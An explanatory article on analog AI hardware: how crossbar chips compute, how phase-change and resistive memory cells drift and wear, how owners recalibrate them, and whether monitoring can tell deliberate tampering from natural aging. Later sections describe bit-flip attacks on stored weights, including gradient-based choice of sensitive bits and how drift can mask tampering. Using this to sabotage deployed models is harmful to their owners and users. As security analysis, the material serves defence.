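# Deliberate degradation of AI hardware and whether monitoring can tell it from natural aging

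## Analog AI chips, faults and the question of cause

An analog AI chip is a processor that stores a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as physical quantities, usually the electrical conductance of tiny memory cells, and calculates by passing current through those cells. A conventional digital processor uses time and energy to fetch weights from a separate memory each time it needs them, while an analog chip calculates where the weights are stored. Designers intend these chips mostly for inference, which means running a trained network. At scale, inference can account for more than 90% of the total energy and cost, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026).

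The drawback of analog AI chips is that they rely on physical quantities that change. Conductances drift and transistors slow with use, and an attacker can cause similar changes on purpose. Someone who finds a degraded chip may therefore want to know how it has changed and whether anyone changed it deliberately.

Current analog AI chips can hold only small models. According to *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest programmable arrays hold about a million parameters, and a whole chip holds fewer than 100 million. Large current models have around a trillion. Analog chips are therefore likely to be used in devices in the field. *Dependability of Future Edge-AI Processors* (Gomony, Gebregiorgis and colleagues, 2023) describes a European research project whose intended uses include Earth-observation satellites, audio devices and traffic monitoring. Some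 of these devices, such as satellites, are hard to inspect, and others, such as roadside cameras, are within almost anyone's reach.

### How a crossbar computes

The central component is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Two common cell types are resistive memory (ReRAM) and phase-change memory (PCM), which both keep their conductance when the power is off. Before use, the chip's control circuits program each cell to a conductance that represents a weight or part of one.

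To run the network, the chip applies a voltage to each row, one voltage per input number. By Ohm's law the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, which takes care of the multiplication. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where by Kirchhoff's current law their currents add up. The current leaving column *i* is therefore

I_i = Σ_j G_ij V_j

where V_j is the voltage on row *j* and G_ij the conductance of the cell where that row meets column *i*. Every column does this at once, so the grid multiplies a whole vector by a whole matrix in one step. At the edges, as *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) explains, digital-to-analog converters turn input numbers into voltages and analog-to-digital converters turn the column currents back into numbers. The second conversion is expensive: in networks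 of many layers it can cost more energy and chip area than the analog calculation itself, as Ulmann and colleagues note.

A grid of two rows and two columns can show what a fault does. The conductances below lie between 16 and 100 microsiemens (µS), the range in which *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well real ReRAM cells hold their state. A cell of 1 µS passes 1 microampere (µA) per volt. Suppose column 1 stands for "cat" and column 2 for "dog", and the column with the larger current gives the answer.

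| | Column 1 (cat) | Column 2 (dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 80 µS, passing 16 µA | 30 µS, passing 6 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 20 µS, passing 2 µA | 60 µS, passing 6 µA |
| Column current | 18 µA | 12 µA |

Cat wins comfortably. Now let the top-left cell lose 3 µS, from 80 to 77. Column 1 falls to 17.4 µA and cat still wins. A coarse converter would not even register the loss: with 16 levels spread over 0 to 40 µA, both 18 and 17.4 round to level 7. (With 256 levels they come out four levels apart.)

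With a different input, 0.1 V on row 1 and 0.12 V on row 2, the undamaged grid gives 10.4 µA for cat and 10.2 µA for dog. The same loss of 3 µS lowers cat to 10.1 µA, so the answer changes to dog. A shifted cell may therefore do no harm on most inputs and still change the answer when the currents are close.

The column current also does not show which cell changed. With the first pair of inputs, column 1 would also fall to 17.4 µA if the lower cell had lost 6 µS and the upper cell nothing. In an ideal grid, driving one row at a time identifies the cell, because only one cell in the column then carries current. Real grids differ from this ideal because their wires have resistance, so voltage drops along them. *2T1R Regulated Memristor Conductance Control Array Architecture for Neuromorphic Computing* (2025) includes such parasitic effects even in its simulation of a 2-by-2 array.

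Weights are often negative, but a conductance cannot be. The usual solution, which Renaudineau and colleagues also adopt, is to give each weight two cells and make the weight proportional to the difference between their conductances. Small weights stored as the difference between two large conductances are therefore the most vulnerable to damage. For example, if the two cells are at 60 and 50 µS, the difference is 10 µS, and a loss of 3 µS in the first cell shrinks the weight by 30%.

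### Weights that are never exact

Digital memory stores a weight as a string of bits. The signals for 0 and 1 are far enough apart that a small disturbance doesn't change the weight. Anyone with a reference copy, a trusted record of the weights the device should have, can check bit by bit whether the stored weights match exactly.

An analog weight almost never equals its target. Gomony and colleagues group the causes by when they arise. At "time zero", when the chip leaves production, a cell's conductance after programming already misses its intended value, and the wires distort the signals. Other errors appear later, including drift, wear from repeated programming, and reads that disturb the stored value. The time-zero errors alone make a network trained in software lose accuracy when its owner writes it to a crossbar, and Ulmann and colleagues conclude that weights that work on one chip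 cannot simply be copied to another. The network needs at least some fine-tuning on the chip that will run it, and later drift may require periodic retraining or recalibration.

A reference copy is still useful for analog chips, but comparing a chip with it shows how much they differ, while the digital check shows only whether they match. Somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable, and any tolerance wide enough for untampered cells also lets an attacker make some changes undetected.

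Whether storage is analog depends more on how the circuit reads a cell than on the material. The same ReRAM cell can serve as a digital bit if the circuit distinguishes only two ranges of conductance. Drift then has no visible effect for a long time, until the conductance crosses the boundary between the two ranges and the bit flips.

### How long a fault lasts

Engineers classify physical faults by duration. Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a thesis on hardware attacks against a memory-protection scheme, uses three classes. A transient fault affects a single execution of an operation. A persistent fault goes on affecting later operations until something overwrites the corrupted value or the system resets. A permanent fault alters the hardware irreversibly, and only repair or replacement ends it. Each class has innocent and deliberate causes:

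| Class | Example without an attacker | Example with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | An unstable power supply corrupts one result | A brief, deliberate dip in voltage corrupts one result |
| Persistent | A cell drifts; a cosmic ray flips a bit | A program flips a bit by disturbing nearby memory |
| Permanent | Years of reprogramming wear out a cell | Someone wears out a cell or transistor early |

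These definitions come from digital systems and need care when applied to a crossbar. A restart clears many digital faults, but ReRAM and PCM cells keep their conductance without power, so a shifted weight remains until the chip reprograms the cell. Gomony and colleagues list drift among the causes of intermittent or permanent faults, but by Schreyer's definitions a fault caused by drift is persistent as long as the cell still accepts a new value. ReRAM cells endure a limited number of writes, so reprogramming them to repair persistent faults wears them out and eventually causes permanent faults.

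### Who could cause one

Gomony and colleagues divide attackers into those with only digital access and those with physical access to the device. When looking for the cause of a fault, it helps to split the digital group in two and add the people who made the chip as another group.

A tenant is a customer whose programs share a chip with other customers' programs but have no permission to access those customers' data. Rowhammer, an existing attack on ordinary computers, suits a tenant because it flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly accessing the adjacent rows. *NeuroHammer* (Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues, 2021) simulated a ReRAM counterpart, in which heat from repeated writes to neighboring cells flips a bit. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on brain-inspired chips, points out that this attack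 has only been simulated, without measurements on a physical crossbar.

Malicious software on the device itself may reach controls that a tenant would not get. Schreyer cites CLKSCREW, an attack that makes a processor miscalculate by misusing power-management settings that software can change. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) describes a slower method that runs a workload chosen to age selected circuits in a processor prematurely and, like CLKSCREW, doesn't need anyone near the machine.

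Someone with physical access can heat the chip, disturb its supply voltage or aim a laser at it. Heating and voltage glitches don't require any change to the chip's protective casing. To flip a chosen bit with a laser, an attacker generally has to remove the casing first. A focused ion beam is even more precise, but it has the same requirement and costs over $100,000 by Schreyer's figures. An opened casing is valuable evidence because aging can't produce one.

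A dishonest supplier can sabotage a chip before the owner first switches it on. The supplier may add a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that stays inactive until a rare condition triggers it, or may alter the manufacturing process. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a study of magnetic memory cells in which a small change to the thickness of an insulating layer raised the error rate on particular handwritten digits and left the others mostly unaffected. They also warn that variability, drift and noise can mask a Trojan's effects in analog hardware. If the owner's records begin on the day of delivery, the owner will compare every later measurement with one taken from a chip that was already sabotaged.

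The attacker's knowledge matters as well as their position. Someone who has the weights and the circuit design can target the few cells that matter most, like the top-left cell in the example, while someone who sees only inputs and outputs has to search for them. In their survey, Sorrentino and colleagues complain that papers on device physics often report noise or robustness without stating what an attacker would know or want, which makes the results hard to turn into security claims. Overall, they judge that the evidence for fault attacks and Trojans on fabricated neuromorphic hardware is still immature and comes mainly from simulations, behavioral tests and isolated prototypes. Such limited evidence is a reason to be cautious about claiming that these attacks are easy, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

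### Detection and attribution

A test can be very good at detecting that a device has changed but no help in attributing the change to a person, because the altered state may be identical whether or not someone caused it. Schreyer observes that a bit flip has the same effect on the system whether it came from an attacker or a cosmic ray. Accidental flips are also common. Schreyer's thesis cites a Mozilla engineer's report that about 25,000 of some 470,000 crash reports in one week were flagged as possible memory bit flips.

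*Silent Blindness* (2026) injects faults into 144 configurations of hardware malware detectors, which are classifiers that monitor a processor for malicious programs. It interprets the results in two ways, either as an attack in which an adversary placed the faults to blind the detector, or as the result of a manufacturing defect or aging that produced exactly the same fault states. The data fit both interpretations equally well because the measurements don't depend on what caused the faults.

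Owners need to distinguish wear from attack because the two call for different responses. A worn device needs recalibration, which means rescaling its outputs or reprogramming its cells, and eventually replacement. If a device was attacked, the owner has to preserve its state, find the route the attacker used and check other devices exposed to the same route.

An owner who mistakes an attack for wear will recalibrate the chip, which overwrites the altered conductances, possibly the best evidence of the attack, and leaves the attacker's access open. The damage can then recur, and each round of reprogramming uses up some of the cells' limited life. Mistaking wear for an attack leads the owner to take working equipment out of service and start a needless investigation.

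On an analog chip, natural drift could easily be mistaken for an attack. Renaudineau and colleagues programmed 3,456 cells with a method they chose partly for its stability. After 90 days, 90.7% had drifted by less than 3 µS, and the other 9.3% had drifted by at least that much. If the same proportion held for the largest array in their study, which has 8,064 cells, about 750 cells would drift that far in 90 days without any attack. An alarm on every such cell would be useless. A handful of deliberate shifts of the same size would also be hard to pick out from the 750, unless their position or timing distinguished them.

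The categories engineers use add to the difficulty. Gomony and colleagues define quality as correct function right after production, reliability as correct function over the working life, and security as resistance to attack. These divisions are sensible for designing a chip, but nobody can say whether a cell that has lost 3 µS of conductance has a reliability problem or a security problem until they know the cause.

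### When there is no reference copy

The cases so far assume that the owner has a reference to compare the chip with. If the network was trained in software, that reference is the original file of weights. Fine-tuning on the chip makes the file out of date, and if the network was trained on the chip from the start, there may never have been a file.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for the extreme case in 2022. The learned values are useful only on the hardware that learned them, so *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the computation "dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because the same program or weights will run on another machine. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) notes that nobody can naturally copy a mortal computation to millions of devices. Its proponents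 accept this limit in the hope of large energy savings.

The experiment by Renaudineau and colleagues shows how a network can end up without a list of intended weights. They trained small classifiers on ReRAM arrays to tell four kinds of bear apart. Weights are usually written by choosing a target conductance, sending a pulse, measuring, and repeating until the cell is close enough. In this experiment, the training rule determined only whether a weight should go up or down. The control circuit then sent one fixed pulse to one of the weight's two cells, and the size of the resulting change varied randomly. No one specified a target conductance for any cell. The classifiers still reached about 89.5% accuracy, against 90.0% for a reference run on the same devices with the standard training method, and kept their accuracy for at least a month.

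Such a chip can still have a reference copy, even though its computation cannot move to another chip. Renaudineau and colleagues read the conductances of their arrays throughout the larger experiments, and an owner could save one full reading when training ends. The saved values might work badly on a second chip, where every cell is a little different, but still be good enough for checking the first. Someone has to take that reading early enough and store it where an attacker cannot alter it. Without it, a later measurement shows only the current conductances, with no earlier values to compare them to.

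Tampering is even harder to identify on a chip that keeps learning in service. Ulmann and colleagues list continual on-device learning as one method that could compensate for imperfect cells, but each legitimate update makes the saved reading slightly more outdated. A weight that differs from the record may have changed through drift, learning or tampering. To tell these apart, the owner would need a trusted log of the updates as well as the conductances. Where each pulse changes the conductance by a random amount, the owner could predict the weights only roughly, even from a complete log.

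Fixing the weights at manufacture would remove some of this trouble. Wright and colleagues propose analog hardware whose weights are part of its physical structure, and they list a reduced potential for malicious modification among the benefits. They expect manufacturing differences to make each device different from the start, and radiation or repeated heating and cooling to damage it over time, so the owner would have to track its performance and eventually repair or replace it. Fixed weights would also be difficult to correct without physically changing the device. Wright and colleagues compare this monitoring to the regular testing of cars, but caution that nobody yet knows the important failure modes of such machines or their symptoms.

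## How analog chips age without an attacker

Engineers have measured how ordinary crossbars age. PCM and ReRAM cells age differently, and the transistors around them age too. An owner has to know these natural changes before they can recognize tampering.

### Drift in phase-change memory

A PCM cell contains a tiny volume of an alloy, usually of germanium, antimony and tellurium (Ge2Sb2Te5, or GST). The alloy conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. To lower the conductance, the chip sends a short, strong current pulse that melts part of the alloy, which then cools too fast to crystallize. The more glass lies in the current's path, the less the cell conducts.

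Glass is not stable. Its atoms go on settling after the pulse, and the conductance falls as they do. The fall follows a power law:

G(t) = G0 (t/t0)^(-v)

Here G0 is the conductance at time t0 after programming, and v, the drift exponent, sets how fast the cell drifts. Suppose the chip first reads its cells 25 seconds after programming. The law then gives these values for two cells with slightly different exponents:

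| Time since programming | Conductance left, v = 0.05 | Conductance left, v = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78% | 74% |
| 1 day | 67% | 61% |
| 1 year | 50% | 43% |
| 10 years | 44% | 37% |

The first cell loses a third of its conductance in a day and about half in a year, by which time it is losing only about 0.014% a day. Because t is measured from the moment of programming, reprogramming a cell restarts the rapid early drift. An owner who doesn't know when the chip last programmed a cell therefore can't tell how fast it should be drifting.

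Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, measured how drift affects a network's accuracy. They stored the 361,722 weights of an image classifier on a prototype PCM chip, with two cells per weight, and ran the rest of the network in software. The classifier started at 93.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Without correction, it fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. By the drift law, a cell with the average exponent of about 0.06 had lost only about 20% of its conductance by then, but the loss weakened the signal in each of the network's 32 layers.

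Those readings cover one day, so the one-year and ten-year rows in the table above are extrapolations. The formula behind them fits the data well, but its physical basis is not fully understood. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *No-drift phase-change memory alloy for neuromorphic computing*, attribute drift to two changes in the glass. The long and short bonds around each atom become more unequal, and defects such as bonds between two germanium atoms disappear. An older explanation was mechanical stress, because stress-free nanowires drifted less. According to *On the origin of in-gap states in amorphous Ge2Sb2Te5* (2026), later measurements on stress-free films were evidence against this explanation. *Resistance Drift in Ge2Sb2Te5 Phase Change Memory Line Cells at Low Temperatures* (2019) argues for a mainly electronic cause, partly because light slowed the drift. At 150 K, the drift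 exponent was 0.09 in the dark and 0.05 under illumination.

Single cells also drift less regularly than the law predicts. In hour-long recordings at very low temperatures, *Resistance Drift in Melt-Quenched Ge2Sb2Te5 Phase Change Memory Line Cells* (2024) found periods in which the resistance fell, so a small rise in a cell's conductance over a few minutes isn't evidence of tampering.

Heat affects PCM in three ways that are easy to confuse. First, it changes the drift exponent only a little. Wang and colleagues give a value of about 0.11 for GST from room temperature to 100 °C. Second, GST crystallizes quickly near 150 °C, which raises its conductance, whereas drift lowers it. Third, a glassy cell conducts better when it is warm, even if nothing in it has permanently changed. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) measured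 an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts for a thin GST film. By the standard exponential formula, warming that film from 25 to 35 °C would raise its conductance by about 44%. The increase disappears when the film cools, but an owner who didn't record the temperature might mistake it for damage.

### Relaxation and retention loss in ReRAM

A ReRAM cell usually conducts through a filament, a thread of altered material that voltage pulses build up or break inside an insulating layer. Atoms in and around the filament keep moving after the last pulse. Engineers tend to call this relaxation when the conductance scatters in the first seconds and hours, and retention loss when the filament slowly loses its shape over months or years. The boundary between the two is loose, and models of AI chips often treat them as one process.

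*VeRA+* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of conductance drift from IBM's simulation toolkit for analog chips. The model adds a random shift to each cell's conductance. After t seconds, the shift has a mean of 0.089 log(t) µS and a standard deviation of 0.042 log(t) + 0.41 µS. If the logarithm is natural, the mean shift is 1.0 µS after a day and 1.7 µS after ten years, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.2 µS. The model also varies each device by about 5%.

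ReRAM therefore ages differently from PCM. PCM cells lose a percentage of their conductance, whereas in this model a ReRAM cell at 10 µS shifts by about as much as one at 80 µS. The mean shift is upward, but the spread is nearly as large as the mean, so most cells gain conductance and some lose it. Other ReRAM cells may not behave the same way. When Dong and colleagues measured their own hafnium-oxide cells one week after programming, they found that the drift depended on the programmed level, and they fitted a separate mean and spread for each of eight levels.

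Heat speeds these changes up. *A free energy landscape analysis of resistance fluctuations in a memristive device* explains that engineers commonly model unwanted transitions in memory cells as thermally activated, meaning that atoms must cross an energy barrier and do so more often when they are hot. A large enough voltage also moves the filament, which is how the chip writes the cell. Reprogramming returns a relaxed cell to its target, but the cell then relaxes again.

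Dong and colleagues also simulated how uncorrected ReRAM drift affects different networks. A small image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, fell from 68.8% to 48.9% after an hour, 35.2% after a day and 9.1% after ten years. BERT-base, a language model tested on judging whether two questions mean the same, fell only from 90.1% to 88.8% over the same ten simulated years. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how far the cells have drifted.

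Rudge, Izzo and colleagues (2025) compared the two cell types directly in *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors*. They simulated a network that steers a spacecraft, using noise and drift models based on data from real devices. After 24 hours, the network's error had grown by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 on PCM and about 1.3 on ReRAM. After 48 hours, it had grown by a factor of 2 on PCM and 1.5 on ReRAM.

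### Noise, and the effect of reading

Two readings of the same memory cell, taken a moment apart, will differ. Cells are now so small that a countable number of atoms determines their resistance, and heat alone can shift a few of those atoms back and forth. Some cells jump between two resistance levels, an effect called random telegraph noise. Cells also show 1/f noise, in which slower fluctuations are stronger. In phase-change memory (PCM), both kinds of noise are inherent to the glassy state, according to *State dependence and temporal evolution of resistance in projected phase change memory*.

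Rudge and colleagues modeled read noise as about 2% of the conductance for PCM and 1% for ReRAM. For an 80 µS cell, 1% is 0.8 µS, so one reading can't establish a shift of that size. Averaging helps to some extent. When Rudge and colleagues spread each weight over eight cells, the network's error halved. Repeating a reading quickly is less useful against 1/f noise, because the slowest fluctuations barely change between readings. In the model Joshi and colleagues fitted to their chip, 1/f noise accounts for the random ups and downs in accuracy, while the steady decline comes from differences in drift between cells.

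Reading can also alter the cell, since every read applies a voltage and passes a current. Engineers call this read disturbance and limit it by reading at low voltage. Syed and colleagues read their PCM cells at 0.1 V, and Dong and colleagues read their ReRAM cells at 0.2 V. The 2019 study of drift at low temperatures lists read current among the factors that affect PCM drift. *Stopping Resistance Drift in Phase Change Memory Cells* (2022) reports an extreme case in which electric fields above 26 million volts per meter, at 85 to 200 K, sharply accelerated the drift and then stabilized the resistance.

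Those conditions are far from normal operation, and the effect of billions of ordinary reads is much less well documented than drift. Read disturbance should depend on the number of reads rather than elapsed time, so it should be worst in the rows the network uses most. Reprogramming corrects it as long as the cell can still store new values.

### Worn-out cells

Writing wears out a memory cell much faster than reading does, especially in PCM, where writing melts the alloy. Repeated melting can separate the alloy's elements until the cell is "stuck" at a low or high conductance and can no longer be reprogrammed.

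*Hybrid In-memory Computing Architecture for the Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) puts the reported endurance of phase-change memory (PCM) at 100 million write-erase cycles. A cell written once per hour would take more than 11,000 years to reach that number, and a cell written once per second would take a little over three years. Normal wear therefore matters mainly for chips that train networks, and a chip that only runs a finished network should hardly wear out its cells. Many newly stuck cells in such a chip would be a reason to check how often it has been written. Endurance varies with the design, though, and a weaker cell could fail much earlier.

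Some cells are faulty from the start. Joshi and colleagues did not screen their chip for defects, and their programming procedure reached its target on 99.1% of the cells meant to hold a nonzero value, leaving roughly 3,000 that missed it. An owner who first checks for bad cells after a year of service could easily mistake such cells for new damage.

Retraining can help a network work around a fair number of stuck cells. When Rudge and colleagues simulated a chip with 10% of its cells stuck at the lowest conductance, the network's error rose from about 0.07 to 0.34. Retraining brought it down to about 0.086. With more than 10% of cells stuck and no retraining, the network did about as badly as an untrained one.

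### Aging transistors

The converters, row drivers and control logic around a crossbar consist of transistors, which age by bias temperature instability (BTI). *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the electric field in a working transistor creates defects that trap charge. These traps raise the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on, and make it harder for charge to move through the transistor. Both effects slow its switching. The best-known form is negative BTI (NBTI), which affects PMOS transistors. A related process, hot carrier injection, slows NMOS transistors.

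The threshold of a new transistor rises by about 50 millivolts over some ten years, at which point Sarmadi and colleagues consider the transistor to be at the end of its life. It rises faster at higher temperature, at higher voltage, and in transistors that spend more of their time under stress. To a first approximation,

delay ∝ 1 / (Vdd − Vth)

where Vdd is the supply voltage and Vth the threshold. The same aging is therefore more harmful at a low supply voltage. Take a transistor with a threshold of 0.3 V. A rise of 50 millivolts makes it about 11% slower at a supply of 0.8 V and 20% slower at 0.6 V.

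Designers absorb the slowdown with a guardband, spare time in each clock cycle. Errors begin when the slowest path through the circuit takes longer than the cycle. This can happen within hours if a chip ages at a high voltage and then switches to a low one, an effect that Sarmadi and colleagues call short-term aging. In their simulation of a digital 14-nanometer circuit at 0.6 V, a moderate level of aging lowered a network's classification accuracy by 50%. Part of the threshold shift fades once the stress stops, so a chip that has rested may pass a test that it failed while hot and busy. (Formulas that predict the lifetime of a stressed circuit path matter mostly for deliberate wear.)

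An analog chip contains such digital logic, so it can have the same timing errors. Aging in a converter would look different, because it could distort every column the converter reads without changing the cells' conductances. Reading those columns through another converter, if the chip allows it, would show whether the fault is in the converter or the cells.

### Recalibration

Since most PCM cells lose conductance together, the simplest correction is to multiply the outputs by one number. Just after it is programmed, the chip runs some known inputs through the crossbar and records the overall strength of the output, s0. Later it runs the same inputs and measures a weaker output, s_t. From then on it multiplies every output by s0/s_t. This method, which *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023) calls global drift compensation, needs no reprogramming.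 A chip could also calculate a separate factor for each column if it could measure each column accurately enough, as *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) notes. On the chip that Joshi and colleagues tested, one factor per layer kept the measured accuracy above 92.6% for a day.

A common factor corrects only the drift that all the cells share. If most cells have an exponent of 0.05, the correct factor after a year is about 2. A cell with an exponent of 0.06 then reads about 13% low, compared with 8% after a day. The relative error is larger for a small weight stored as the difference between two cells, such as the pair at 60 and 50 µS from the previous section. If the first cell has an exponent of 0.06 and the second 0.05, their corrected readings after a year are about 52 and 50 µS, so the difference has shrunk from 10 µS to about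 2. In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022), the computing error also kept growing despite rescaling on each core, because the exponent depends on a cell's conductance and varies from cell to cell.

Joshi and colleagues went further with a method called AdaBS. Many networks contain batch normalization, a step that uses stored averages and spreads to keep each layer's signals in a suitable range. AdaBS sends a set of known images through the aged chip and recalculates those stored values. With 2,600 images, it kept accuracy above 93.5% over the one day measured, 0.9 points better than the single factor. Extrapolating from their model of the chip, they estimate that the advantage grows to 1.8 points after a year.

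VeRA+, the method of Dong and colleagues, does not measure the chip at all. The ReRAM weights stay as they are, and a small digital memory adds a correction to each layer's output:

correction = b ⊙ (B (d ⊙ (A x)))

x is the layer's input, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Every layer uses the same random matrices A and B, which never change. Only the short vectors b and d depend on the chip's age. Before deployment, the designers simulate drift at increasing ages and train a new set of b and d whenever the simulated accuracy falls below a chosen limit. The chip then loads the set that matches the time since it was programmed. Eleven sets were enough to keep the accuracy loss within 2.5%. They take up 5.15 kilobytes, while Dong and colleagues estimate that an AdaBS-style correction needs 7.5 megabytes.

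In simulations using IBM's drift model, VeRA+ kept up to 99.77% of drift-free accuracy after ten years. That figure is for a small classifier on CIFAR-10; the same classifier kept 97.14% on CIFAR-100. Dong and colleagues also ran one-week tests on their own ReRAM cells. They took statistics from 200 cells at each of the eight levels, and they wrote a whole classifier to ReRAM arrays and read it out a week later. VeRA+ brought accuracy close to the drift-free value in this test too. No measurement on these cells extends beyond one week, and ten years is about 500 times as long.

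Designers can also prepare a network before programming it so that a given shift in conductance does less harm. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) mix the weights mathematically so that a few large values don't dominate a crossbar, then undo the mixing digitally. In their simulation of ReRAM one day after programming, with coarse converters, this raised an image classifier's accuracy from 37.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.5% without analog errors. A reference copy for checking the cells has to contain the mixed weights, because those are what the cells store.

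These methods differ in how they treat evidence of tampering. Suppose someone heats a year-old chip so that every cell loses another 10% of its conductance. At the next calibration, the global factor rises from about 2.0 to 2.2, and the network works normally again. The owner can see this jump and compare it with the drift law only if they have kept the earlier factors. AdaBS can compensate for such a change in the same way. VeRA+ bases its corrections only on elapsed time, so unexpected damage keeps causing errors that are visible in the network's outputs. Reprogramming uses energy and erases the altered conductances themselves.

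### Cells that drift less

Better devices could remove much of the problem. Syed and colleagues built PCM cells with a thin carbon film alongside the phase-change material. During a read, the current flows through the film, which doesn't drift, instead of through the glass. In the glassiest state, the drift exponent was up to 20 times lower than in conventional cells. The median exponent over 64 cells of one variant was 0.006. If the drift law holds for that long, such a cell would lose about 8% of its conductance in a year instead of half. The film also makes the cells less sensitive to temperature. Its activation energy is 0.10 electronvolts, so warming from 25 to 35 °C would raise the conductance by about 13% instead of 44%. The cells' endurance is less clear, since the paper's text gives 1 million write cycles and a figure caption gives more than 100 million.

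Wang and colleagues instead changed the alloy to a chromium telluride, CrTe3, which forms a glass with few of the bonds that rearrange over time. They measured an exponent of about 0.001 over ten hours, and again after three days of storage. At 165 °C it rose only to about 0.004. An exponent of 0.001 would mean a loss of about 1.4% in a year, though this is also an extrapolation, from days of data.

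Low drift would also make tampering easier to notice. On a chip with an exponent of 0.05, a cell that has lost a tenth of its conductance in its first few hours is behaving normally. On either of the new kinds of cell the same loss would be conspicuous. For chips with conventional cells, normal aging looks like this:

| Change | Rate | Direction | Spatial pattern | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
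| PCM drift | Fast at first, then ever slower; at v = 0.05, each tenfold increase in time takes 11% of what is left | Conductance falls | Nearly all cells together, at slightly different rates | Reprogramming restores the value and restarts the drift |
| ReRAM relaxation and retention loss | Grows with the logarithm of time; a mean of about 1 µS in the first day in IBM's model | Both ways | Scattered from cell to cell | Reprogramming restores the value, and relaxation begins again |
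| Read noise | Always present, about 1–2% of the conductance | Both ways | Separate in each cell | Fluctuates back without intervention |
| Read disturbance | Depends on the number and strength of reads | Varies with cell type and voltage | Probably strongest in the busiest rows | Reprogramming restores the value |
| Write wear | Depends on the number of writes; reported PCM limit about 100 million | Cell sticks at a low or high value | Cells with the most writes, besides scattered factory defects | None |
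| BTI | About 50 millivolts in ten years; faster with heat, voltage and use | Transistors switch more slowly | The most stressed circuits, and any columns they serve | Partial recovery once the stress stops |

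## Attacks that flip stored weight bits

Flipping one bit of a weight in digital memory can change the weight by half its range at once, whereas aging changes an analog weight gradually. In simulations, fewer than 20 such flips have ruined large networks. Most of this research concerns ordinary digital processors, but it matters for analog chips too, because their weights usually pass through digital memory before reaching the crossbar.

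### What a single bit is worth

Owners often quantize a network before using it, which means rounding each weight to a whole number of small, equal steps so that it fits in 8 bits. Computers normally store such a number in two's complement. The top bit counts as −128 and the other seven as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A weight of 0.37 in steps of 0.01 has the code 37, which is 32 + 4 + 1. Flipping one of its bits has these effects:

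| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Code | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00100101 | 37 | 0.37 |
| Lowest, worth 1 | 00100100 | 36 | 0.36 |
| Fourth from the right, worth 8 | 00101101 | 45 | 0.45 |
| Second from the left, worth 64 | 01100101 | 101 | 1.01 |
| Top, worth −128 | 10100101 | −91 | −0.91 |

Flipping the lowest bit hardly changes a weight, while flipping the top bit turns a moderate positive weight into a large negative one. But the damage has a limit, because the 8-bit codes in this example can only represent weights from −1.28 to 1.27.

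Floating-point numbers have a much wider range. In the 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, 23 bits (the mantissa) hold the digits, and eight bits (the exponent) set the scale. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) notes that flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 1.5 changes it by about one ten-millionth. The top exponent bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 1, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128, so 0.75 becomes about 2.6 × 10^38. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) simulated one such flip in a randomly chosen weight of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, and the network stopped working.

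### How the error spreads, and how attackers find sensitive weights

A wrong weight produces a wrong sum, which feeds into the next layer and can affect every layer after it. Errors in early layers can therefore grow more, because they pass through more layers. Rakin and colleagues tested this on VGG16, another image classifier, using CIFAR-10. Twenty chosen flips in the first layer cut its accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.6%. In ResNet networks, however, which have extra connections that skip layers, the most damaging flips were spread fairly evenly. Rakin and colleagues warn that their explanation may be too simple for other designs.

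Weights also differ in how much the output depends on them. During training, a computer calculates a gradient for each weight, the slope of the network's error (its "loss") with respect to that weight. The same number gives a rough estimate of the harm from a flip:

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

Suppose a flip would change either of two weights by 1.28. If their gradients are 0.001 and 0.5, the estimated increases in loss are about 0.001 and 0.64, so the second weight is more sensitive. The estimate is crude because the gradient can vary over such a large change, but it separates a few sensitive weights from millions of others. An attacker needs the weights and some sample inputs to calculate it.

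Owners can use the same calculation for protection. *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023) suggests estimating each weight's sensitivity and placing the most important weights in the crossbar rows and columns with the fewest faulty cells.

### Thirteen chosen bits and a hundred random ones

The best-known result in this field is from 2019, when Rakin and colleagues quantized ResNet-18 to 8 bits, giving it about 93 million weight bits. Quantization lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 69.8% to 69.5%. Flipping a median of 13 chosen bits over five runs then lowered it to 0.1%, which is what guessing would achieve. The larger ResNet-50 needed only 11 flips among 204 million bits. They made all these flips in software, so the experiment established which flips would be harmful but not how easily an attacker could produce them in a real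 memory.

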